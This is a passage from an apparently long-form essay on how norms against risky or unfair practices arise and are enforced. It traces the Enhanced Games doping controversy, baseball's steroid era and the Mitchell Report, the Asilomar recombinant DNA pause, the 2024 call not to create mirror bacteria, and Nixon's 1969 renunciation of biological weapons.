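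Sports bodies moved against the Enhanced Games before they took place. In June 2025 World Aquatics, the swimming federation, decided to ban anyone who took part in, supported or endorsed such an event. College News' *The Enhanced Games Debuts in Las Vegas Amid Doping Debate* (2026) also quotes a joint statement by the athletes' commissions of the IOC and WADA, which called the Games "a betrayal of everything that we stand for." Witold Banka, WADA's president, favored life bans for participants, according to The Sports Examiner's *Banka re-elected as WADA president as U.S. Anti-Doping seethes*. Under the World Aquatics rule, a coach who never touches a drug risks a ban for praising the event, so the disapproval now covers supporting doping as well as doing it. The organizers responded by suing under antitrust law for as much as $800 million, Reuters reported. They accused WADA and two swimming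 bodies, World Aquatics and its American member USA Swimming, of breaking the law in trying to "crush" their event.

Governments mostly condemned the Enhanced Games without stopping them. Marathon Handbook's *WADA Condemns "Enhanced Games" as Threat to Athlete Health and Clean Sport* reports that governments with seats on WADA's board rejected the event outright, and Sport Integrity Australia, a government agency, called it dangerous and unethical. WADA asked governments and police to examine whether the athletes, or the doctors who supplied them, were breaking the law, and called on the United States to stop the Games. In AFP's *WADA calls on US to stop 'dangerous' Enhanced Games*, Travis Tygart, the head of the American anti-doping agency, agrees that the event is a bad idea but accuses Banka of using it to distract from WADA's failings, including its handling of positive tests from 23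 Chinese swimmers in 2021.

In 1999 the American government sent its drug policy director to Lausanne to demand tougher anti-doping rules. In 2026 no one stopped the Enhanced Games from going ahead in Nevada, and their reported backers included the investor Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Enhanced Games* (2026). The norm against doping had depended on a few governments caring about it, and the most powerful of them no longer appeared united in supporting it.

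The sporting results were underwhelming. The organizers said 38 of the 42 athletes had taken drugs under medical supervision, yet only one beat a world record time. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev covered 50 meters freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 faster than the record, in a high-tech suit that ordinary competitions ban. Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn won the two 100-meter sprints, and *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026) reports that both said they had taken no drugs. Kerley's time would have placed him last in the 2024 Olympic final.

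Support for the idea is more common among people who treat athletes than the official statements suggest. Hu and colleagues anonymously surveyed 323 sports doctors and other health professionals before the event, and 30 percent were willing to help athletes use banned drugs under medical supervision where the law and anti-doping rules allowed it. The researchers recruited respondents partly through personal contacts, so the true share could be quite different. Still, few sports doctors would say so under their own names, and WADA's rules forbid those who work with its athletes from helping them use banned drugs.

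By August, the event's finances looked like a bigger threat to it than official censure. The company behind the Games lost almost $62 million in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from staging them, according to Cadena 3's *Los Juegos Mejorados* (2026). It has since announced a much cheaper online series, and a second Games is in doubt. The bans may have contributed to these problems by keeping stronger athletes away, since a swimmer with an Olympic career ahead would have risked it by competing in Las Vegas.

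## Steroids in American baseball

On 7 June 1991 Fay Vincent, the commissioner of Major League Baseball, sent the clubs a memorandum that listed anabolic steroids among the drugs the sport prohibited. Congress had recently made steroids controlled substances and raised the criminal penalties for misusing them. But nobody tested major league players at random, and baseball disciplined none of them for steroids over the next eleven years.

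George Mitchell, a former majority leader of the US Senate, later investigated the period for the commissioner's office. In *Report to the Commissioner of Baseball of an Independent Investigation*, Mitchell (2007) found that few witnesses had known that the policy covered steroids before 2002. By contrast, every clubhouse had to post the rule against gambling, and officials read the whole rule aloud to players each spring. A club that failed to report a player's drug use risked a fine of $250,000, later $2 million, but no commissioner ever imposed one.

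For years the players' union blocked random tests, citing privacy. When the owners wrote testing clauses into about 550 contracts in the mid-1980s, arbitrators struck the clauses down. But the owners did not try very hard to get testing. In 1994 they proposed a drug program that covered steroids, then dropped it. Rob Manfred, who later became their chief labor negotiator, conceded to Mitchell that economic issues had mattered more.

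Some people already disapproved. In 1988 Boston fans chanted about steroids at the Oakland outfielder José Canseco, who flexed his biceps and tipped his cap to them. In 1995 the San Diego star Tony Gwynn called steroids "the big secret we're not supposed to talk about," and Frank Thomas of the Chicago White Sox said he would love to see testing. Many former players later told Mitchell they had thought the drug use was grossly unfair, and one recalled players often complaining that somebody on steroids was "taking my spot." This looks like preference falsification, and the 1995 remarks are better evidence of it than the later interviews because players had little to gain by objecting at the time.

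Nobody knows how many players used steroids. In an anonymous 1991 survey of 880 players, only 1.5 percent said they had ever taken them. The players admitted to using amphetamines and some hard drugs much more often, so the researchers saw little sign of lying. But the pitcher Jack Armstrong later estimated that 20 to 30 percent of players had taken large doses between 1988 and 1994.

### The bottle in Mark McGwire's locker

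In August 1998, Mark McGwire of the St. Louis Cardinals was chasing the single-season home run record when an Associated Press reporter noticed a bottle of androstenedione in his locker. The body converts this substance into testosterone. American shops sold it legally without a prescription, and baseball allowed it, although the International Olympic Committee and the National Football League banned it.

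McGwire said everybody he knew in baseball used the same things. Other players mostly defended him, and the Cardinals announced they had no objection. Their manager, Tony La Russa, wanted to bar the agency's reporters from the clubhouse and told Mitchell that McGwire had left the bottle in plain sight because there was nothing to hide. Lewis Maharam, a sports doctor who called andro cheating, recalled that baseball's medical director phoned to warn him that baseball would sue unless he shut up.

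Baseball and the union then paid for a study of whether andro raised testosterone. The study found an average increase of 34 percent, according to the House Committee on Government Reform Democratic staff's *Full Committee Hearing on Steroid Use in Baseball* (2005). The results appeared in February 2000, but major league players were still allowed to use andro until 2004, when the federal government moved against it.

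Bud Selig, by then commissioner, and several colleagues in his office said the episode did more than anything else to make them think baseball might have a drug problem. In January 2001 team doctors told Selig that steroids were common and were hurting players. That June he imposed random tests on the minor leagues, where most players had no union to stop him. In the first year, 9.1 percent of the tests were positive for steroids.

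### Ken Caminiti and the 5 percent trigger

In June 2002 Ken Caminiti, the National League's most valuable player of 1996, told *Sports Illustrated* that he had used steroids that season, and estimated that at least half of major leaguers used them. *Under Mounting Pressure* (DeIuliis and DeIuliis, 2013) traces how media coverage influenced baseball's steroid policies, but newspapers had been printing similar estimates since 1995 with little result. After Caminiti's confession, reporters could name a star who had used steroids, and the owners and the union were already negotiating a new contract.

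A Senate subcommittee held a hearing within weeks, and several senators pressed Don Fehr, the union's director, to accept testing. Marvin Miller, Fehr's retired predecessor, called the owners' proposal "moral grandstanding." On 30 August, just before a strike deadline, the owners and the union agreed on a contract through 2006 that included steroid tests for the first time.

Under the agreement, players would take anonymous tests in 2003, with no penalties. If 5 percent or more of the tests were positive, mandatory random testing would start in 2004, and a player who failed twice could face a suspension. Otherwise, testing would stop. Gary Wadler, a doctor who worked with the World Anti-Doping Agency, objected that a 5 percent failure rate should count as a disaster rather than a threshold.

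Of 1,369 tests, 96 (7 percent) were positive. The union disputed 13 of these, but without them the figure was still 6.1 percent. Players knew they would be tested during the season, so the true rate of use was almost certainly higher. They could have avoided mandatory testing by staying clean for a few months, but too many did not. As with doping itself, each player's incentives conflicted with the players' shared interest, which helps explain why. Because the tests were anonymous, a player who kept using steroids faced no personal penalty for a positive result, but everyone would be subject to the program if enough tests were positive.

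The tests did not remain anonymous. In April 2004 federal agents searched two testing firms for the records of ten players and took data that they believed would identify everyone who had failed. The union went to court to get the data back. In 2005 the union and the owners agreed that either side could suspend testing if a government investigation sought the results of particular players. When a union can refuse testing, verification requires the consent of the people being tested, and they have less reason to give it if outsiders may later use the results against them.

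### From the BALCO raid to the House hearing

In September 2003 federal agents raided the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), a California company that supplied athletes with THG, a steroid designed to escape detection. Its owner, Victor Conte, later received a four-month prison sentence, according to Play the Game. The investigation soon reached baseball, and several players appeared before a grand jury, which, unlike the commissioner's office, could compel testimony.

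President George W. Bush denounced steroids in sport in the State of the Union address on 20 January 2004 and called on athletes, owners and unions to act. Three weeks later the attorney general announced indictments in the BALCO case. Selig responded by telling club executives and managers not to comment on BALCO or performance-enhancing drugs. At a Senate hearing in March, John McCain told Fehr that if the union did not act quickly, Congress would look for a legislative remedy.

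In January 2005, with almost two years left on the contract, the union agreed to change it. A first positive test would now bring a ten-day suspension instead of confidential treatment. The league and the union also banned human growth hormone, although no urine test could detect it.

Baseball's leaders hoped this would settle the matter. Then in February Canseco published *Juiced*, a memoir that named other players and described injecting some of them. Selig's office declined to investigate. Tom Davis, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Government Reform, had at first been reluctant to hold a hearing because baseball had assured him the problem was under control. He and the committee's senior Democrat, Henry Waxman, now called the commissioner, the union and several star players to testify on 17 March.

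The text of the January agreement, which the committee obtained, said that a first offender could be fined up to $10,000 instead of suspended. CNN's *Congress Holds Hearing on Steroids in Baseball* (2005) records Davis objecting that a suspension would at least make the offense public. Manfred assured Congress that suspensions would be automatic, but the discrepancy did not help baseball's case for regulating itself.

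McGwire refused to discuss his own history, telling the committee, "I'm not here to talk about the past" (History News Network). Less than seven years earlier, he had kept andro on a shelf in view of reporters. Rafael Palmeiro of the Baltimore Orioles denied ever using steroids and failed a test within six months, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Michigan Public (2007) described the hearings as the big turning point in public relations terms. The rules had started to change three years before, but the hearing forced famous players to face questions under oath on television.

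### What Congress threatened

The clearest threats came from Jim Bunning, a Kentucky senator and Hall of Fame pitcher who had helped found the players' union. In *Restoring Faith in America's Pastime* (2005), the House Committee on Government Reform's transcript of the March hearing, Bunning calls the new penalties "puny" and says Congress could amend the labor laws and repeal the sport's antitrust exemption if baseball fails to fix the scandal.

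These threats were aimed at both the owners and the union. The owners stood to lose from repeal of the antitrust exemption, which dates from a 1922 Supreme Court ruling and lets each club keep a local monopoly. Federal labor law gave the union the power to refuse tests, and Congress could take that power away. The Clean Sports Act, which Davis and McCain sponsored that spring, would have imposed a two-year ban for a first offense and a lifetime ban for a second, the same penalties Olympic athletes faced.

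In April Selig asked the union for much longer suspensions, and on 15 November 2005 it agreed to reopen the contract again. A first positive test for steroids would now bring a 50-game suspension, a second a 100-game suspension, and a third a permanent ban. Fifty games is just under a third of a season, still less than a sixth of the penalty the bill proposed. The agreement also introduced testing for amphetamines, which players had been publicly known to use since a pitcher's memoir of 1970, but a first positive test for them carried no suspension.

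The union was entitled to wait until the contract expired. It probably acted sooner because a negotiated penalty had become safer than one written by Congress. A newspaper survey of 568 players, which Davis cited at the hearing, supports this explanation. Although 79 percent thought steroids had played a part in record-breaking performances by some leading players, 69 percent thought the January policy, with its ten-day suspension, was already strict enough. Eight months later, their union accepted a 50-game suspension. Pressure from members who wanted clean competition may have made testing easier to accept, but it does not explain the much longer penalty.

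Fans do not seem to have forced the change either. About 73 million people attended major league games in 2004, after the survey tests and the BALCO raid. Only 22 percent of Americans thought Congress should get involved in baseball's problems, according to a Rasmussen poll cited in Origins' *Pro Sports Can Run, But They Can’t Hide*. (That question was about intervention by Congress, and somebody could answer no to it while strongly favoring drug tests.)

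### Whether it was a moral panic

Many people thought Congress was putting on a show. On the day of the hearing, Henry Aaron, a Brookings Institution scholar who shared his name with the home run champion, called it "just grandstanding" in The Christian Science Monitor's *US Congress as baseball's cleanup hitter*. Aaron correctly predicted that Congress would not legislate. None of the six bills introduced that year became law, but baseball changed its rules before Congress had to act.

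The magazine Reason argued that commentators had grossly exaggerated the health risks of steroids, that the worst harms came from the black market, and that a "moral panic over drug use" was driving politicians. History News Network compared the hearing to the anticommunist investigations of the House Un-American Activities Committee, where people took a witness's silence as a confession.

Waxman (2005), in *Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, replied that the bill was less about sport than about public health. The share of high school students who said they had used steroids had risen from 2.2 percent in 1993 to 6.1 percent in 2003. In March, the parents of two young ballplayers who had killed themselves after using steroids testified. Teenagers do imitate athletes, but these figures don't measure how much of the rise was due to baseball. Two years later, Mitchell cited estimates of 3 to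 6 percent and an apparent decline.

Baseball's own record gave Waxman a better argument. In 1973 a House committee chairman, Harley Staggers, found drug use in professional sports "alarming" but trusted the commissioner to deal with it. The commissioner announced that baseball had no significant problem. Thirty years later the sport had still not suspended anyone for steroids. The critics were probably right that some politicians enjoyed the publicity and that the medical claims went beyond the evidence. But they offered no good reason to think that baseball would have acted without pressure, and every increase in penalties followed a hearing.

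### Whether players stopped

The minor leagues have the longest series of test results because testing began there in 2001. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers of tests and positive results that Mitchell reports.

| Year | Tests | Positive | Share | First positive led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,850 | 439 | 9.1% | Treatment |
| 2002 | 4,719 | 227 | 4.8% | Treatment |
| 2003 | 4,772 | 173 | 3.6% | Treatment |
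| 2004 | 4,801 | 78 | 1.6% | Suspension |
| 2005 | 5,961 | 106 | 1.8% | Suspension, 50 games from August |
| 2006 | 6,433 | 23 | 0.4% | 50-game suspension |

The rate of positive tests fell by more than half before a first offense carried any suspension, so testing seems to have mattered even with weak penalties. The rate barely changed between 2004 and 2005, then dropped sharply in the first full season of 50-game suspensions. This is what we would expect if players weigh the penalty against the chance of being caught, although some of the decline may only mean that they learned how to pass the tests.

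In the major leagues, the share of positive tests fell from 7 percent in 2003 to about 1 percent in 2004, when 12 of 1,133 tests were undisputed positives. Another 27 results were in dispute or might have come from andro-like supplements that baseball still permitted. Including those 27 would raise the 2004 share to 3.4 percent, so the improvement in that first year may have been much smaller than baseball claimed. Twelve players served suspensions after positive steroid tests in 2005, two in 2006 and three in 2007.

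Selig appointed Mitchell in March 2006, after a book about BALCO made new allegations against players. In his report, published on 13 December 2007, Mitchell concluded that all thirty clubs had employed players involved with performance-enhancing drugs, and that club officials, the union and the commissioners shared the blame for the slow response. Testing appeared to have reduced the use of detectable steroids, but players had switched to human growth hormone because the tests could not detect it.

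Mitchell had no power to compel testimony. The investigators tried to reach almost 500 former players, and 68 agreed to talk. The union discouraged current players from cooperating, and none volunteered information. Much of the evidence against individuals came from Kirk Radomski, a former New York Mets clubhouse employee who had sold drugs to players and was cooperating with federal prosecutors. Andscape's *Ten years ago, the Mitchell Report rocked Major League Baseball* notes that the report named more than 85 players. However, a player who bought from a dealer the government never caught had a good chance of staying off the list.

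### The Hall of Fame

The National Baseball Hall of Fame honors the sport's best players, and a candidate needs votes from 75 percent of the participating baseball writers. Within days of the 2005 hearing, commentators expected the writers to reject McGwire, who would normally have been a certain choice. The writers rejected him repeatedly, both before and after he admitted in 2010 that he had used steroids as well as andro.

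Barry Bonds, who holds the career home run record, and the pitcher Roger Clemens both denied knowingly using steroids. Each spent ten years on the writers' Hall of Fame ballot, ending in 2022, without being elected, and a separate committee passed over both again in December 2025. Alex Rodriguez and Manny Ramirez also fell short in the most recent writers' vote, in January 2026. Baseball had suspended those two under its testing program, so they had broken a well-known rule that officials enforced. McGwire's best seasons came when his employers defended him and nobody tested players for steroids, but the writers judged him by the later standard too.

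The stigma also fell more on players than on the people who ran the sport. Clubs and commissioners had left the 1991 policy unenforced while home runs drew crowds, and Mitchell held them partly responsible. Selig, one of those commissioners, still entered the Hall of Fame in 2017.

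## The pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, a group of leading molecular biologists asked their whole field to stop some experiments, although no law required it and nobody was known to have been harmed. Cyclists and baseball players, by contrast, resisted new rules until police or Congress intervened.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and then joining the pieces. They can put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. By 1974 researchers had grown pieces of toad and fruit fly DNA this way in *Escherichia coli*. Common strains of this bacterium live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or part of a tumor virus, might spread from a laboratory into the population. As early as 1972 some leading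 researchers had postponed further work for this reason, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

### From a letter to a rule

In the summer of 1973, scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, and Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published a letter about the request in *Science*. On 26 July 1974, the Academy's committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, responded in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) by asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.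 Other work could continue, though the committee urged caution with animal DNA.

The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines, and called for an international meeting in early 1975.

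Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had carried out some of the experiments that prompted the letter, were among its eleven signers. In Granovetter's terms, people with much to lose by stopping had gone first. Scientists waiting to see what their rivals would do now knew that several of the strongest had publicly promised to stop.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter set up no way to verify compliance, so the claim can only mean that no violation came to light.

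The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists from the United States and a dozen other countries met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether to end it. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of physical containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out, and filtered or burned the exhaust air.

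Participants also relied on biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A researcher copying unidentified pieces of monkey DNA would need both weakened bacteria and the second-highest level of physical containment, because primate DNA might contain a virus that could infect people. The second-lowest level was enough for frog DNA. Participants still deferred a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They planned from the start for the restrictions to loosen, agreeing that standards should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more.

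Turning these principles into a formal rule took another 16 months. An NIH committee finished its draft in December 1975, but the new NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. By spring 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists," as Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, and opponents in several communities were threatening to get local bans. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, before completing an environmental impact statement, even though this exposed it to a lawsuit.

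The guidelines were not law, but researchers who ignored them could lose their NIH grants. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the research they funded. Most companies complied voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

### The halt in Cambridge

That summer Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop the research at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Vellucci warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended experiments that needed the second-highest level of containment while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York also held hearings.

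In February 1977, after roughly half a year, the Cambridge council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. Many scientists had dreaded local control, but after months of study the city reached a position close to their own.

### The bills in Congress and the relaxation of the rules

The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories, and a federal committee concluded that only a new law could cover all research. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. On 23 February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that any remaining indifference disappeared two weeks later, after a bitter public forum at the National Academy of Sciences. Scientists and their organizations then lobbied hard against the bills, and over the next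 two years Congress lost interest.

No bill passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Fredrickson, who was a party to the dispute because he wanted flexible guidelines rather than a statute, gives more weight to the lobbying. The two explanations are compatible, because lobbying works better on a divided legislature.

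The case for a law was also getting weaker. Within six months of issuing the guidelines, NIH could see that they needed revision. Fredrickson says the molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infectious disease, who could have explained that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers reviewed the evidence at a workshop in June 1977, and NIH published a first proposed revision that September. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, thirty months after the originals and almost four and a half years after the Berg letter. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment level for others and gave research institutions more responsibility for enforcement.

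Revising the rules took about two years, roughly as long as it had taken to get from the letter to the first guidelines. Hearings and government review took up much of that time. The public gained influence even as the restrictions eased, because the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more members from outside science to the NIH committee. Fredrickson had doubts about this at first but came to think it calmed the politics.

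Commercial biotechnology was growing at the same time. The participants at Asilomar could still write that the technique had no practical application. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 drug companies were discussing the proposed revisions with NIH. Regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria in 1982. The biologists therefore agreed on their pause before much revenue depended on the work. A pause in 1982 would also have had to overcome objections from investors and patients.

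### Why scientists complied

Only a few groups had the skills to do these experiments in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. The pause covered a small part of the field, and scientists could expect a meeting within months that might let them resume. Each scientist therefore lost little by observing the pause, as long as rivals did the same.

Rivals could also check on each other to some extent, because biologists got credit for an experiment by publishing their methods. Anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had broken the pause.

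This safeguard was imperfect. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified, then repeated the work with a certified one. In May the laboratory's directors announced the success without mentioning the breach. By then the guidelines had replaced the moratorium, and insulin had obvious commercial value.

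NIH's money probably mattered more in the later period. During the original pause, NIH had no guidelines to attach to its grants, so scientists mainly feared their peers' disapproval, along with the possibility of stricter control later. Those fears were enough to sustain the pause for seven months. But by early 1976 the voluntary agreement was weakening, and it probably would not have lasted much longer without a funder behind it.

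### Restraint or self-protection

Admirers of Asilomar credit scientists with giving up useful experiments because of a risk that nobody had demonstrated. Fredrickson calls these beginnings "honorable" and argues that scientists should respond the same way the next time they face such uncertainty.

Critics thought the profession was keeping control of a decision that belonged to the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest because it would regulate research it also paid for, though he disliked the intrusion on scientific freedom as well. The agenda at Asilomar was also narrow. Some opponents thought it wrong to alter the code of life at all, and better containment could not meet that objection.

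The order of events supports the admirers' account of 1974. Congress was not yet considering bills to regulate the research when Berg and colleagues drew attention to a danger that few outsiders had heard of. If scientists had only wanted to avoid interference, they would have done better to keep quiet.

The critics are more convincing about 1976 and 1977. Fredrickson says that NIH issued the guidelines partly to protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments. Scientists then fought bills that would have extended similar rules to everyone and penalized violations. They reasonably preferred guidelines, which NIH could revise more easily than Congress could amend a law, and the original rules did turn out to be too strict. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of this research caused no epidemic. But that outcome does not resolve the complaint about who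 should have decided, since nobody knew in 1975 that the fears were exaggerated.

### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Thirty-eight scientists published an article in *Science* in December 2024 calling on their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the World Health Organization (WHO) reports an estimate that the ability to do so is at least a decade away (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026).

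Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria all act on molecules of a particular shape, so they might fail against mirror bacteria. An escaped strain could infect people, animals and plants while spreading through the environment. The 38 scientists concluded that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They applied this even to organisms with built-in safeguards. Two of them explained in Think Global Health that someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove such safeguards.

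Opinion had changed quickly. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror* that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun working toward a mirror cell at around the same time. Less than six years later, both signed the warning and explained in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* why they now wanted such work to stop. As in 1974, some of the people calling for restraint were giving up their own project.

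Researchers' behavior seems to have changed at once. A spring 2025 article in Think Global Health reported no known remaining research that aimed to create mirror bacteria. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, fifty years after the original conference. Several American funders also said they would not support attempts to create mirror life.

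A formal rule came on 20 July 2026, 19 months after the article. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and prohibited federal funding for it. The government had already paused some funding for gain-of-function research in 2014. It enforces the new policy through its grants, as it did the NIH guidelines of 1976. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

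Other countries have mostly only issued warnings. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But in October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* noted that no binding global ban existed. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start working on legislation and treaties early because they take so long.

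Some scientists doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Ireland reports that computer simulations support the fear about antibiotics, but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, wants laboratories to test this directly, which they could do without making a mirror organism.

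Scientists disagree more about which earlier steps to give up. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make some medicines easier to manufacture, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Some scientists would prohibit making one, while others would allow it as long as nobody put it in a cell. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert discussion in January 2025, distinguishes individual mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself. That distinction protects useful drug research, but it leaves open how close researchers may come to making a working mirror cell.

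The norm against making mirror bacteria came before the technology, so people have given up very little by following it so far. No company sells the bacteria, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicine without them. Apparent compliance in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what people would do if they could build a mirror bacterium within a month. Other research is making it more feasible to build one. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of the ordinary handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

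Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after years of supervised experiments had done no harm. A norm against something that does not yet exist is harder to correct. Nobody can build a similar record with mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules, without first creating them. If the fears are exaggerated, scientists will have to show it from tests on mirror molecules.

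## The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. A treaty followed, but the Soviet Union broke it for almost twenty years. Compliance was hard to check because weapons laboratories do not publish their work. The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 could check on one another to some extent through their publications.

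The American program began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. Nixon ended it just as 25 years of effort had produced usable weapons, as *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology notes. The United States therefore gave up weapons it already had, unlike the biologists who now refuse to make mirror bacteria.

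A norm against using biological weapons already existed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, though countries could still make and store them. The United States had signed it, but the Senate had never approved it. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, recalled that during his eight years on the National Security Council in the 1950s these subjects were "really considered taboo." The lack of discussion protected the program because nobody had to justify it.

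### Dead sheep and a television broadcast

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after an Army aircraft released nerve agent in a test at nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The Army compensated the ranchers without admitting liability. The journalist Seymour Hersh published a book on the chemical and biological programs the same year.

On 4 February 1969 NBC broadcast a television report on chemical weapons. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, watched it and later said it showed how little Congress had known, according to a chronology by CBW Events, which tracks chemical and biological disarmament. McCarthy began questioning the Army, and that spring he publicized its plan to carry thousands of tons of old chemical weapons across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic. In July a nerve agent leak at an American base on Okinawa sickened about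 two dozen people.

Americans were also protesting the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists had petitioned President Lyndon Johnson to stop using them and to review the whole policy. Many foreign governments thought the Geneva Protocol already prohibited American forces' use of tear gas.

Nearly all of this anger concerned chemical weapons. But officials and journalists used a single abbreviation, CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, so anger over dead sheep and defoliated forests was also directed at the biological weapons program, which had caused neither.

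### Seven months from memo to decision

On 30 April 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of both programs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a secret hearing the same day and printed an edited transcript, *Chemical and biological warfare* (1969), in June. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended the review to President Nixon, citing confusion about policy and "increasing public concern." In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) told the agencies to report by 5 September.

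They missed the deadline, mainly because Laird's own department was late. Diplomats were getting impatient, according to summaries of the declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the American delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, and the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons.

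Outside scientists also had access to Kissinger. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had helped organize the 1967 petition, knew him from the university. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol that circulated privately in September 1969. Meselson has often described asking an officer at the Army's laboratory in 1963 why the country wanted germ weapons. The officer answered that they would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States could afford expensive weapons and most of its potential enemies could not.

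(Advice from scientists does not always prevail. President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 against the advice of the government's own scientific committee.)

By October the National Security Council staff had narrowed biological weapons policy to a few options, ranging from a full arsenal to purely defensive research. They thought lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility." The effects were hard to control or predict, and retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve much. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. Weapons that only incapacitated people might help against a poorly equipped enemy that could not escalate, but only if the United States was willing to use them first.

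The staff weighed this doubtful benefit against the political damage, which they judged unacceptable for a full arsenal and serious for anything beyond defense. Defensive research was also the only option that would let the United States support the British treaty. Laird's office recommended it, and according to the typed summary all other agencies agreed. Somebody added "except JCS" by hand, meaning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. Time's *Defense* correctly reported afterwards that Nixon had rebuffed the generals' argument that America had to match the Soviet Union, but their civilian superiors had been on his side.

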